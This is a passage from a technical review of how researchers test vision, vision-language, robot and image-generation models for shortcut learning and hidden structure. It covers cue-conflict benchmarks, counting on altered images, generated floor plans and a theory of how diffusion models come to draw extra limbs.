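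Part of the dispute is about words. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", whereas Burgert and colleagues would treat the contours of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles from short stretches of contour, wherever they appear, could count as "biased towards texture" in the first experiment and "reliant on local shape" in the second. Both results fit a network that depends on small-scale details and makes little use of their arrangement.

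*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises shape bias for being a relative score, and the suppression experiment for still using ratios and not fully accounting for low-level texture. It proposes a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which scores models by mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 point for ranking the right label first, half a point for ranking it second, and so on.

### The same pieces in a different order

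Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested arrangement directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from identical pieces. In one pair, 16 square patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They generated the pairs with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the model predicted the noise for each arrangement, and they combined the two predictions so that the patches gradually came to fit both pictures.

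Their configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model recognises both pictures:

score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Random guessing among nine categories would get both pictures right 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%. A model that ignores arrangement has the same evidence for both pictures, so it can't reliably get both right, and becoming worse at recognizing texture doesn't help. Rearranging the patches also changes what appears where their edges meet, and a model could use those changes without recognizing the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNet, a network that examines only small regions, including ones that cross these edges, and it scored near chance.

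The 86 models tested scored from almost nothing to nearly human level. Ordinary accuracy predicts little about these scores, as two vision transformers of the same size show. The one trained only on labels scored 76.35% on ImageNet and 23.61% on the anagrams, while SigLIP, which learned from images with text, scored 74.96% and 77.78%. Nine categories give 72 ordered pairs, and the reported scores are consistent with a test of that size, so each anagram score has a margin of error of about 10 points, far less than the 54-point gap between these two models.

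Training on repainted images greatly raised the shape-bias score but barely raised the anagram score. The last row of the constructed table shows how this can happen. Across the models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

The 2018 claim is therefore true of some older networks' preferences when shape and texture conflict in these particular images. It doesn't show that convolutional networks can't use shape, and a high shape bias doesn't show that a model uses the arrangement of parts. Someone who needs to know whether a model can use arrangement should test that separately, as the anagrams do.

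### Counting the legs of familiar animals

A model can say how many legs a dog in a photograph has either by counting them or by remembering that dogs have four. Both methods give the right answer on an ordinary photograph. To tell them apart, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses images in which the dog has a fifth leg.

The researchers had an image generator draw side views of well-known animals and then add one leg to each. People discarded the unclear pictures, leaving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The researchers asked the models a neutral question, "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and tested the models on optical illusions and on grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

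The five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) all scored 100% on the unaltered versions of the familiar subjects. On the altered set, they averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% on questions about legs. Yes-or-no questions about illusions raise the overall average, because the models scored 50.87% on them, where guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks.

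The models could have got perfect scores on the originals by remembering the numbers, without being able to count. The wrong answers are better evidence of a shortcut, because 75.70% of all answers matched the familiar number. A model that was merely bad at counting would have given a wider spread of numbers. Vo and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' vision encoders, and it reached 95.26% on leg counting, so information about the extra leg was available inside the models even though their answers didn't reflect it.

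The result was different on the grids, where the models were right about the odd cell 22.44% of the time and followed the surrounding pattern 43.45% of the time. The other third or so of their answers were wrong in some other way, so a bias towards the pattern can't explain all their errors.

Removing the backgrounds raised the average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the background triggers the familiar answer. That seems right but incomplete, because the familiar answers fell by about 41 percentage points while the correct ones rose by only about 21, so roughly half of the lost familiar answers became different mistakes. Neither telling the models to check their work nor showing them examples of five-legged pumas helped much. On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% with more reasoning, then fell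 as reasoning increased further. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the altered pictures are hard to judge at a glance.

Making the pictures was also difficult. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. (The next section uses requests of this kind as a test.)

They found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) provides a more detailed retest, which sorts the answers to altered images into correct, familiar and other. These are its results for GPT-5:

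| Type of question | Original images, correct | Altered images, correct | Altered images, familiar answer | Altered images, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 5.8% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 2.3% |

The counting result is very similar to the earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern, scoring 84.1% on the originals and 19.5% on the altered images, and giving the familiar answer 73.7% of the time. The medical result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 also got many of the original questions wrong. In industry, it did better on the altered images than on the originals, so a habit of giving the usual answer wasn't the main cause of its errors there.

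These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The only way to find out is to test them on altered images. *CounterCount* (2026) is another benchmark for this bias in counting.

### Crossing tasks with cues

When there are two possible answers and two versions of a cue, the tester can use all four combinations. The Waterbirds dataset works this way. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, report the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on each combination:

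| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 95.3% | 40.8% |
| Water bird | 12.5% | 77.0% |

The overall accuracy of 62.6% looks mediocre but doesn't show what is wrong. The four figures show that the background affected the classifier's answers much more than the bird did. The classifier answered "land bird" for 95.3% of the land birds on land and 87.5% of the water birds on land, so changing the bird made a difference of only 8 points. On water, the difference was 18 points. Changing the background made a difference of 55 points for land birds and 64 for water birds.

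When there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer on a conflict case is the one the cue predicts. Accuracy well below 50%, such as the 12.5% for water birds on land, is therefore the sign of a shortcut, as with HANS.

Robots can fail in more ways. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In training, task A always came with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test crossed them, giving the instruction for task A with cue B, and the reverse. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed attempts in which the robot tries the task that matches the cue:

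shortcut rate = attempts at the cue's task / all crossed attempts

In one simulation, the cue was the camera angle, and the two tasks involved bowls in different places. An attempt counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. The table gives the results for the largest difference in camera angle, before and after a training change that Gerigk and colleagues call task scrubbing. The last column covers the remaining attempts.

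| Model | Success, trained pairings | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Other failures, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0, scrubbed | 69% | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5, scrubbed | 45% | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA, scrubbed | 74% | 73% | 0% | 27% |

Before scrubbing, π0 and π0.5 ignored the instruction almost completely. SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero but still failed 90% of the crossed attempts. The last column includes failed attempts at the right task, so some of those failures may be due to poor execution. Poor execution can't explain SmolVLA's results in a second simulation, where the cue was the background colour. It succeeded in 98% of attempts with the trained pairings and 5% of the crossed ones, again with a shortcut rate of zero. The crossing disrupted its behaviour without making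 it follow the cue, which the shortcut rate alone would not reveal.

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the model is trained to make it fail. This keeps changing the visual signal for the task, so the written instruction becomes the more reliable cue. Task scrubbing worked well for SmolVLA. For π0.5, one of the three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and performance on the trained pairings also fell. The method needs task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues tried it only on pairs of tasks.

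Another test used a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour revealed the task, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of the crossed attempts and never took the shortcut. When a blue towel in the background also revealed the task, success fell to 47.5% and the shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. For a variant with a different language-and-vision backbone, the shortcut rate rose from 17.5% to 100%. These figures come from one training run per condition and 20 trials per combination, but the direction of the change fits earlier evidence that networks rely more on prominent cues.

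### A cue that a model did not take up

A model won't necessarily learn a shortcut even when a cue in its training data predicts the class perfectly. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained sound classifiers on five classes: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they made one training set in which every clip of that class also contained a second sound, such as laughter with the applause, and another in which none did. The clips of the other four classes were the same in both sets and didn't contain the second sound, so in the first set that sound identified the class perfectly.

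They then tested each model trained with the extra sound on clips with and without it. Performance fell significantly without the sound in four cases: applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech and liquids with female speech. For dogs with a clock, performance went from 0.791 to 0.797, not a meaningful change. Perhaps barking was easier for the model to detect than a clock, though the experiment didn't test this. With only about 50 dog clips in each test set, the experiment could also have missed a slight dependence on the clock.

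The largest fall was for liquids, from 0.847 to 0.579. Each figure is the average of the model's recall on the target class and its recall on everything else. The second recall can't change, because the model and the other clips stay the same. The share of liquid clips that the model recognised must therefore have fallen by about 54 percentage points, twice the fall in the average.

The clips with and without the extra sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier. The models trained without the cue help check this. They scored 0.829 on both sets of liquid clips, but 0.845 on the bird clips with wind and 0.762 on those without. Nearly half of the fall for birds, from 0.889 to 0.713, could therefore be because the clips with wind are easier. For this reason, testers should train a second model without the suspected cue if they can.

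### Finding cues that nobody suspected

The tests so far require the tester to name the cue in advance. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to fix a shortcut. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the correction methods compared need every example labeled for whether the cue is present.

Bolaños and colleagues tried to find the cues automatically. They silenced short stretches of each clip or replaced them with noise, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They kept only the moments that affected the output most, had six audio-language models describe them, and used a language model to find descriptions that recurred within a class. A description counted only if at least three of the six models agreed on it.

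This procedure named three of the four cues the classifiers had learned: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the birds, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to listen to before recognising it as wind. It correctly didn't mention a clock for the dogs. It also produced false leads, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, so its output is best used as a list of possible cues for a person to check.

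Methods for images often start from attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model's answer. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes an older method, SpRAy, that sorts these maps into clusters for a person to inspect. If the maps in one cluster all highlight the same corner of the picture, that corner may contain a watermark. Slice discovery instead looks for groups of examples on which the model does badly. It can find a problem without revealing which cue is responsible.

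Achara and colleagues' method finds several spatial patterns of shortcut use within one dataset that an average map would blur together. It compares three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. The tester has to know the attribute in advance, so the method can only locate cues that the tester already suspects.

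Two newer methods look for spurious cues inside the network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained model's internal activations into separate concepts, then uses gradients on held-out images to find concepts that may be spurious. It doesn't need labels for the cue. Suppressing these concepts substantially improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer relate to each other. It looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased setting, and gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. This method requires a good idea of what an unbiased setting contains.

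Any cue found in these ways is still only a candidate. An attribution map can highlight the right region while the model uses it for the wrong reason, as the two models trained on the *GridVQA-X* shapes showed. The tester should therefore build new cases where each proposed cue disagrees with the truth. For the bird classifier, this would mean adding wind to recordings without birds and checking whether it starts to label them as birds.

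## Asking image generators to draw what parts and rooms are for

An image generator can draw a convincing bicycle without connecting wheels with rolling or pedals with feet. One way to test for that connection is to describe a part by its use and ask the model to identify it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022), in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, tried this with prompts such as "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". The labels should point to the wheels, which anyone can check.

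Marcus had first considered pictures of impossible scenes. One, from the graphic designer Irina Blok, showed a cup that held coffee despite its holes, and his eight-year-old asked why the coffee didn't fall out. Such pictures are hard to judge because an impossible scene has no correct appearance. The cup might be a physical error or an acceptable surreal drawing, and a person might draw the same thing.

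Marcus got poor results from Stable Diffusion, which he described as the most popular image generator at the time. He asked for a person with "the parts that hold things" in purple, then tried nine more times and got one marginal success. However, the model also had trouble with "draw a white bicycle with green wheels", which uses the part's ordinary name. A model that can't colour the wheels when the prompt names them will also fail when the prompt describes them by their function, even if it has learned that wheels are for rolling. The 2022 pictures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model had learned what parts are for.

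### Writing a prompt with a right answer

A tester who wants to measure function separately could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a part whose use is common knowledge, and write down the acceptable answers before generating anything. "The parts that roll on the ground" could mean the wheels or only the tyres, so both should count. "The parts that hold things" is looser, because it could include a person's arms or pockets.
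2. Ask for a mark that is easy to see, such as a colour or a label, and require that nothing else has it. Otherwise a bicycle that is green all over would pass.
3. Repeat the request with the part's ordinary name.
4. Add a case where the usual part is the wrong answer. In a picture of a car carrying a bicycle on its roof, only the car's wheels roll on the ground.
5. Generate many pictures for each version, and give them to a scorer who doesn't know which version produced which picture.

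The third step allows a simple comparison:

cost of describing the use = success with the ordinary name − success with the described use

Suppose a model colours the right part in 34 of 40 pictures (85%) when the prompt contains the word "wheels" and in 22 of 40 (55%) when it contains "the parts that roll on the ground". Describing the use instead of naming the part lowers the success rate by 30 points. If the model had succeeded in only 6 of 40 pictures (15%) with the ordinary name, the drop could not have exceeded 15 points, and the test would have been unlikely to detect a problem with function.

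The comparison tests the whole product, not the image generator alone. In ChatGPT, for example, a language model may turn "the parts that roll on the ground" into "the wheels" before any drawing starts. So if the product does almost as well when a part is described by its function as when it is named, that doesn't show that the image generator itself connects wheels with rolling.

### The same 17 prompts, eight months apart

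The computer scientist Ernest Davis ran similar experiments in 2022, with ten prompts about unusual parts of animals and objects. In November 2024, he gave ChatGPT-4o those ten prompts and seven of Marcus's, and reported the results in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024). He repeated all 17 in July 2025 for a second report with the same title (Davis, 2025).

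Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don't Ride This Bike!*, describe the procedure. ChatGPT first received the original prompt. If the picture was wrong, the tester explained the problem as clearly as possible and asked for another. If that was also wrong, the tester explained again and allowed one last attempt. (In practice, a few of the conversations ran to a fourth prompt.)

By Davis's count, ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 prompts in 2024 and on 4 in 2025. Each prompt allowed three attempts, which made passing easier than if only the first picture had counted. A model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of the prompts. Real attempts aren't independent, since the feedback may help and the model may also repeat itself. When Davis asked for a violin without a bridge in 2024, all three pictures were almost identical, and all had a bridge. On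 first attempts alone, his notes show three clear successes and two arguable ones in 2024, and 11 successes in 2025, so the improvement didn't depend on the extra attempts.

Only four of the 17 prompts describe a part by its use. Here they are with the green-wheels prompt, which serves as a partial control because it gives the part's ordinary name:

| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
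| Label a part of a ladder that you stand on | Failed | Right first time |
| Label the parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground | Failed | Right first time |
| Colour the parts of a person that hold things | Failed | Right first time |
| Colour the parts of a bicycle that you push with your feet | No written verdict | Failed because one pedal stayed hidden |
| Colour the wheels of a bicycle | Failed because the seat and handlebars were green too | Right first time |

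ChatGPT's written replies from 2024 help show where the failures occurred. It said that only the hands were purple in its second picture of the person, but there was purple throughout the picture. For the bicycle, it correctly listed the wheels, tyres and rims as the parts that roll, then drew a bicycle with the front and rear wheels mislabelled. The language model had evidently found the right parts, and the error came in drawing or labelling them. The 2025 failure doesn't seem to be about function either, since Davis complained that he couldn't see the second pedal, not that the wrong part was orange.

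### What still went wrong in 2025

Davis asked an image generator for an aeroplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own, and after three attempts the aeroplane still had both kinds of wings. The model failed to replace a part, but that is little evidence of whether it connects wings with flight.

The coffee cup with many holes is closer to physics, but it brings back the problem that Marcus had wanted to avoid. As Davis noted in 2024, the prompt never said there was coffee in the cup, so an empty cup would have been correct. That year's picture showed coffee pouring from holes above the liquid but not from some of those below. In 2025, the cup stayed full despite its holes. ChatGPT then correctly explained that such a cup would leak and offered to draw one with a solid inner liner, which is physically possible, but the new picture had no visible liner. This was the clearest failure,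 because the picture did not match the design ChatGPT had just proposed.

In 2025, the first picture of the bicycle without wheels had a front wheel and a broken chain. Davis then asked for an unbroken chain and for the frame as it would look with the wheels off, but the chain was still wrong on the third attempt. He concluded that the AI apparently has "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic", but one conversation is too little evidence for that. The request is also harder than it looks, because on most bicycles the rear sprockets come off with the wheel, leaving the chain hanging loose. The chain should still form a closed loop, which the tester can check in any picture.

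Davis added an eighteenth prompt in 2025, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and counted it as a failure too. The first picture showed two pedals placed so that nobody could have ridden the bicycle, and the second showed only one pedal. This prompt is perhaps the best test of hidden structure in the set, because it doesn't mention that the cranks point in opposite directions so that one foot can push down while the other comes up. A tester could extend it by asking for the bicycle from several viewpoints and measuring the angle between the cranks in each picture.

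### How much can 17 prompts show?

If 6 of 17 prompts succeeded in 2024, the success rate was 35%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 59%. In 2025, 13 succeeded, a rate of 76%, with an interval of about 53% to 90%. The intervals overlap. Davis used the same prompts both times, so a paired test makes better use of the data than comparing the intervals. It uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the two systems were equally good, each change would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline.

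Going from 11 failures to 4 suggests seven improvements, but the notes on individual prompts show eight. The 2024 notes record ten failures and leave two prompts without a verdict: the orange pedals and the bicycle without wheels. Both of these failed in 2025. If just one of them failed in 2024, the total matches Davis's 11, and the other one got worse. With eight improvements and one decline, the exact paired test gives:

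*p* = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.039

If both failed in 2024, there were 12 failures, eight improvements and no declines, and *p* is about 0.008. (Marcus and Davis gave the 2024 total as 13, which doesn't match the item notes.) The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance on either reading of the notes. Much of it probably came from the new image generator that OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o in March 2025, between the two runs.

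The evidence is much thinner for function alone. Three of the four prompts improved, and the fourth has no verdict for 2024. Even if it counts as unchanged, three improvements out of three give a *p* of 0.25. Davis also ran only one conversation per prompt and judged the pictures himself. The prompts had been public since 2022, so pictures made from them could have entered later training data.

### Labels in their usual places

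A later post by Marcus, *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, returns to the labelled bicycle. Marcus doesn't identify the version of the model, so the result is hard to place in the series. The picture looked better than his earlier examples, but a rear brake was labelled "seat stay", the large rear gear was labelled "rear brake", and the label for a spoke pointed at blank space.

According to Marcus, the model misplaced the brake label because it combined the usual position of a modern brake with a drawing of an older bicycle. Many modern bicycles have disc brakes at the centre of the wheel, but the bicycle in the picture had an older kind that grips the rim. If Marcus is right, the model used a shortcut, putting the label where brake labels usually go instead of on the part that stops the wheel. One picture can't establish this, but a tester could run a conflict test by requesting both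 kinds of bicycle many times and counting how often the label stays near the centre of the wheel when the brake is at the rim.

Marcus also asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, because the internet has hundreds of labelled pictures of ordinary bicycles that a model could imitate. The result had a gear mechanism jammed into the back wheel and a "rear brake" that was part of the rack. He concedes that the average person couldn't draw this correctly either. A fair comparison would test people who know bicycles but can't draw, perhaps by asking them to point out the errors in a finished picture.

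Davis's list of his experiments, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, includes no reruns after July 2025. Generators have changed since then. For example, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes a card for Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026. Current generators may not fail in the same ways.

### Buildings that look right

Architecture has many parts with fixed names and rules, so experts can judge whether a picture is correct. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave 30 prompts to five image generators in January 2025. Twenty prompts were for building styles, such as Byzantine or Art Deco, and ten were for parts and ornaments. Each generator was to produce four pictures per prompt, for a total of 600. (The methods section gives 120 combinations of prompt and generator, but the results give 150, which matches 5 × 30.) Two architectural historians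 scored each picture as accurate or inaccurate and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The generators averaged 42%, from 32% for Microsoft's to 52% for Google's Imagen 3. The four pictures in a set usually succeeded or failed together. If every picture had an independent 42% chance, all four would be right in about 3% of sets and all four wrong in about 11%. The actual figures were 31% and 42%. Part of this is because some prompts are harder than others, but the 600 pictures clearly aren't 600 independent trials. A tester with a fixed budget would learn more from adding prompts than from generating extra pictures for the same prompt.

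The best evidence of a shortcut comes from pictures of three kinds of capital, the top of a column. A Doric capital is plain, an Ionic one has large scrolls, and a Corinthian one has carved leaves. The success rates were 5% for Doric and Ionic and 95% for Corinthian. About 60% of the Doric and Ionic pictures looked like Corinthian capitals.

A generator that drew carved leaves on every capital would score nearly 100% on the Corinthian prompt, so the Doric and Ionic prompts are the conflict cases.

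Magrill and colleagues suggest that a bias towards texture may explain the excess ornament. But the evidence for that bias comes from experiments on classifiers, and Burgert and colleagues dispute what those experiments showed. Magrill and colleagues also propose a simpler explanation, that the generators fall back on a familiar form when the requested one is rare or poorly labelled in the training data. Prompts they classed as common averaged 2.05 accurate pictures out of four, against 0.76 for rare ones (*p* = 0.049). However, one of the two scorers assigned these classes, and nobody counted how often each term occurs in the training data, so the explanation remains untested.

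The experiment mainly tests whether the pictures follow convention. The historians also considered whether a structure was plausible, but a generator can draw a Doric capital with the right shape on a column that holds up nothing. A test of function could use the pendentive, a curved piece that fills each upper corner of a square room so that a round dome can rest on top. The prompt would be "colour the parts that let the round dome rest on the square room", with "colour the pendentives" as the control.

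Image generators can get even the number of floors wrong. In *Can Generative AI Models Count?*, Xu, Li and Yang (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand prompts for buildings of one to seven floors, and 19.4% of the pictures had the right number. A model that always drew three floors would have scored about 14% if the prompts were split evenly among the seven floor counts. Stable Diffusion's accuracy was highest for three floors (32.5%) and lowest for one (6.6%), which fits a tendency to draw mid-sized buildings.

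Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on 25,172 pictures of buildings with automatically written captions that included the number of floors. Its accuracy rose to 51.2%, which they take as partial support for the idea that the original captions lacked this information. The extra pictures may also have helped, so a useful control would have been to train on the same pictures with the floor numbers left out of the captions.

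### From photographs to a floor plan

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out an apartment's layout from photographs of its rooms. A single photograph may show a doorway, but not how the whole apartment fits together. For each of 50 apartments, models received about 20 interior photographs and had to draw a floor plan with black walls, green doors and a red dot in every room. Image generators drew the plan directly, while language models wrote code to draw it.

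A program turned each plan into a graph, with rooms as points and doors as the connections between them, and compared it with the real plan. Half of the score is the overlap between the two sets of connections:

overlap = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

Another 20% depends on whether the rooms have the right numbers of doors. The total number of rooms and how densely they connect count for 10% each, and the number of doors and their orientation count for 5% each.

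The program identifies rooms by their rank in size, not by their function, so a slight error in size can count as several errors in the connections. Suppose an apartment has, from largest to smallest, a living room (1), a bedroom (2), a hall (3) and a bathroom (4), and the hall has a door to each of the others. The true connections are 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. If a drawing has the right doors but makes the hall slightly larger than the bedroom, these two rooms swap numbers and the connections become 1–2, 2–3 and 2–4. Only one of the five distinct connections is in both plans, so the overlap is 20% and the drawing loses 0.40 of a possible score of 1.

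This happened to the human participant, who attempted 12 of the apartments. The person's plans all had the right connections, but some had the wrong size order. The person still scored well above every model. Petersson and colleagues suspect that a different scoring method would widen the gap.

The baseline labelled "random" came from models that drew typical apartments without seeing any photographs. It is therefore a partial-input test, and harder to beat than random lines would be. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 beat it by a statistically significant margin. Most of the systems didn't, so there is no evidence that the photographs helped them draw better plans.

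The models scored low for different reasons. Google's Nano Banana kept drawing furniture and windows, which the rules forbade, so the program often couldn't read its plans. This makes its score weak evidence of whether it had worked out the layout. OpenAI's GPT Image mostly followed the rules and still scored about the same as the baseline, which is better evidence that it had trouble with the layout itself.

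Petersson and colleagues also tested whether the models would do better if they could revise their work, as the person had done. They gave two AI agents a computer on which they could look at the photographs repeatedly and change their drawings. The agent based on GPT-5 never looked at its finished plan. The one based on Claude 4 Opus revised its plans, but its final scores were not significantly above the baseline.

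Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes a second version, which tests only agents and lets them keep a notepad from one apartment to the next. On its scale, 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan, so its scores aren't comparable with the raw scores from 2025. A person scored about 0.59 on a subset of the apartments. The scoring counts a mirror image of the plan as correct. That is reasonable for testing which rooms connect, but someone following a mirrored plan would turn left where they should turn right.

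### Can anyone walk through it?

A floor plan can have the usual rooms in the usual places and still be unusable. Blueprint-Bench would penalise a bedroom with no door only as one missing connection, plus small losses elsewhere. When a model invents a plan, there is no real apartment to compare it with, so the tester has to check directly whether the plan is usable.

One way to score a generated apartment is to mark walls and furniture as blocked, widen them by half the width of a person, and find all the floor that a person could reach from the entrance. The score is the share of rooms reached, so an apartment with five rooms, one of which nobody can enter, would get 80%. A model could still do well by copying common layouts, so the tester should also ask for the same apartment for someone in a wheelchair. The gaps should become wider, but a model that has learned only where furniture usually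 goes may leave them as they were.

OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5* describes a related task in which the model receives an empty office floor plan and must arrange a restricted set of objects in it. Evaluations then identify where the layout fails. Such a test could include checking whether people can reach every desk.

A more demanding experiment sent a simulated robot into rooms that it had seen only through the doorway. Bhattacharjee, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MatterDoor*, selected 100 doorway views from three-dimensional scans of real buildings. The robot had to reach an object, such as a shelf or a sink, in the room beyond. The method has four steps:

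1. A vision-language model estimates whether the object is likely to be in the room.
2. An image generator extends the view beyond the doorway, producing up to 100 versions of the hidden part.
3. Other models identify the objects in each version and estimate their distances, which turns the picture into a three-dimensional room.
4. A planner looks for a path that reaches the object without a collision in as many of these imagined rooms as possible.

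Bhattacharjee and colleagues then replayed the path in the scan of the real room. They compared it with a planner that knew only the visible area and guessed a random position for the object, one that used a single generated room, and one that had the real room. These are the results for 173 tasks:

| Information used for planning | Reached the object | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Visible area and a random guess | 6.9% | 81.5% |
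| One generated room | 4.1% | 97.1% |
| 100 generated rooms | 23.1% | 42.8% |
| The real room | 100% | 7.5% |

With 100 generated rooms, the robot reached the object about three times as often as with a random guess, and collided about half as often. So the generated rooms contain some useful information about what is out of sight. They are still a poor guide to any particular room, since the robot failed to reach the object in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and using a single generated room was worse than guessing.

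Other figures from the experiment look much better, but the replayed paths are stronger evidence of whether a robot could use the predictions. The object appeared in 90.3% of the generated rooms, but the prompt named the object, so this mostly measures whether the generator followed its prompt. In 90.1% of the samples, the box around the generated object was within a metre of the box around the real one. However, the reported placement error of 2.26 metres is the average distance between the objects' centres minus an allowance for variety among the samples, so the centres were at least that far apart on average.

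The comparison with random guessing isn't quite fair, because the random planner had one guess, while the other could spread its risk over 100 rooms. A better control would give the planner 100 rooms with furniture in typical places for a kitchen or bedroom, made without an image generator. If this worked equally well, the generator would have added nothing beyond typical layouts. The tester could also choose rooms where the furniture is in an unusual place but the view through the doorway contains a clue, such as a pipe leading to a sink on the far wall. In those rooms, the typical layout and the clue would lead the robot to different places.

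## Checking anatomy that the surface does not show

A hand is a convenient test of hidden structure because most people can spot an impossible one. A typical hand has 27 bones, with three in each finger and two in the thumb, so the joints sit at fixed places along each digit. The outer two joints of a finger are hinges that fold towards the palm, barely bend backwards and don't bend sideways. A photograph shows only the effects of this structure, such as the creases over the joints and the poses people can hold.

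A picture often shows only part of a hand. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of drawing hands to the objects and other body parts that cover them, both in training pictures and in new ones. A hand holding a mug, for example, may correctly show only three fingers.

The number of fingers is visible on the surface, so a model could learn it from clear photographs without representing any joints. A correct count is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the skeleton. A wrong count is more puzzling, because almost every hand in the training data has five fingers.

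### Why a diffusion model might draw an extra limb

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain extra limbs and original images by the same mechanism. Diffusion models produce original images even though a model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, such a model would compare the noisy image with every training image and move it towards the closest matches. As the noisy image approached one of them, the pull towards that one would strengthen until the two were identical.

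Convolutional networks can't do this, for two reasons. One is locality, which means that the update to each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. The other is translational equivariance, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under both constraints. Leaving out the factors for the noise level, its update to a pixel is:

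update = Σ *W*(patch) × (centre of patch − current pixel)

The sum covers every window-sized patch of every training image. Each patch's weight *W* is the probability that the pixel's surroundings are a noisy version of that patch, and the weights add up to 1. Distant parts of the picture can therefore turn into pieces of different training images.

Suppose the training set has just two images, one all black and one all white, and the local denoiser's window is 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can only produce those two images, but the local one can produce any black-and-white image in which every pixel matches the majority colour in the window around it. For example, it can produce a picture with a black half and a white half, even though that picture was not in the training set.

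The extra limbs come from the size of the window. Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks and found that it shrinks as the image gets clearer, to less than about five pixels near the end. By then, if two regions are further apart than the window's width, the network has no information about how many legs there are when it determines whether each region becomes a trouser leg.

Suppose a hand has seven places where a finger could form, and each forms one independently with probability 5/7. The average hand has five fingers, but only 32% of hands have exactly five. Real models do better because the windows are larger early on, when the overall layout takes shape.

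### Where the local account holds and where it stops

The theory predicts that, given the same starting noise, its equations should produce nearly the same picture as the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli tested this on small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They measured agreement with *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match, and the median was between 0.89 and 0.96 for most combinations of network and dataset. The abstract gives somewhat higher figures for some datasets than the detailed results do. The equations had no trained weights, though Kamb and Ganguli set the window sizes to match the networks.

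The equations also reproduced specific mistakes, including trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in these networks, but none of the datasets was a collection of hand images, so applying the account to fingers is an extrapolation.

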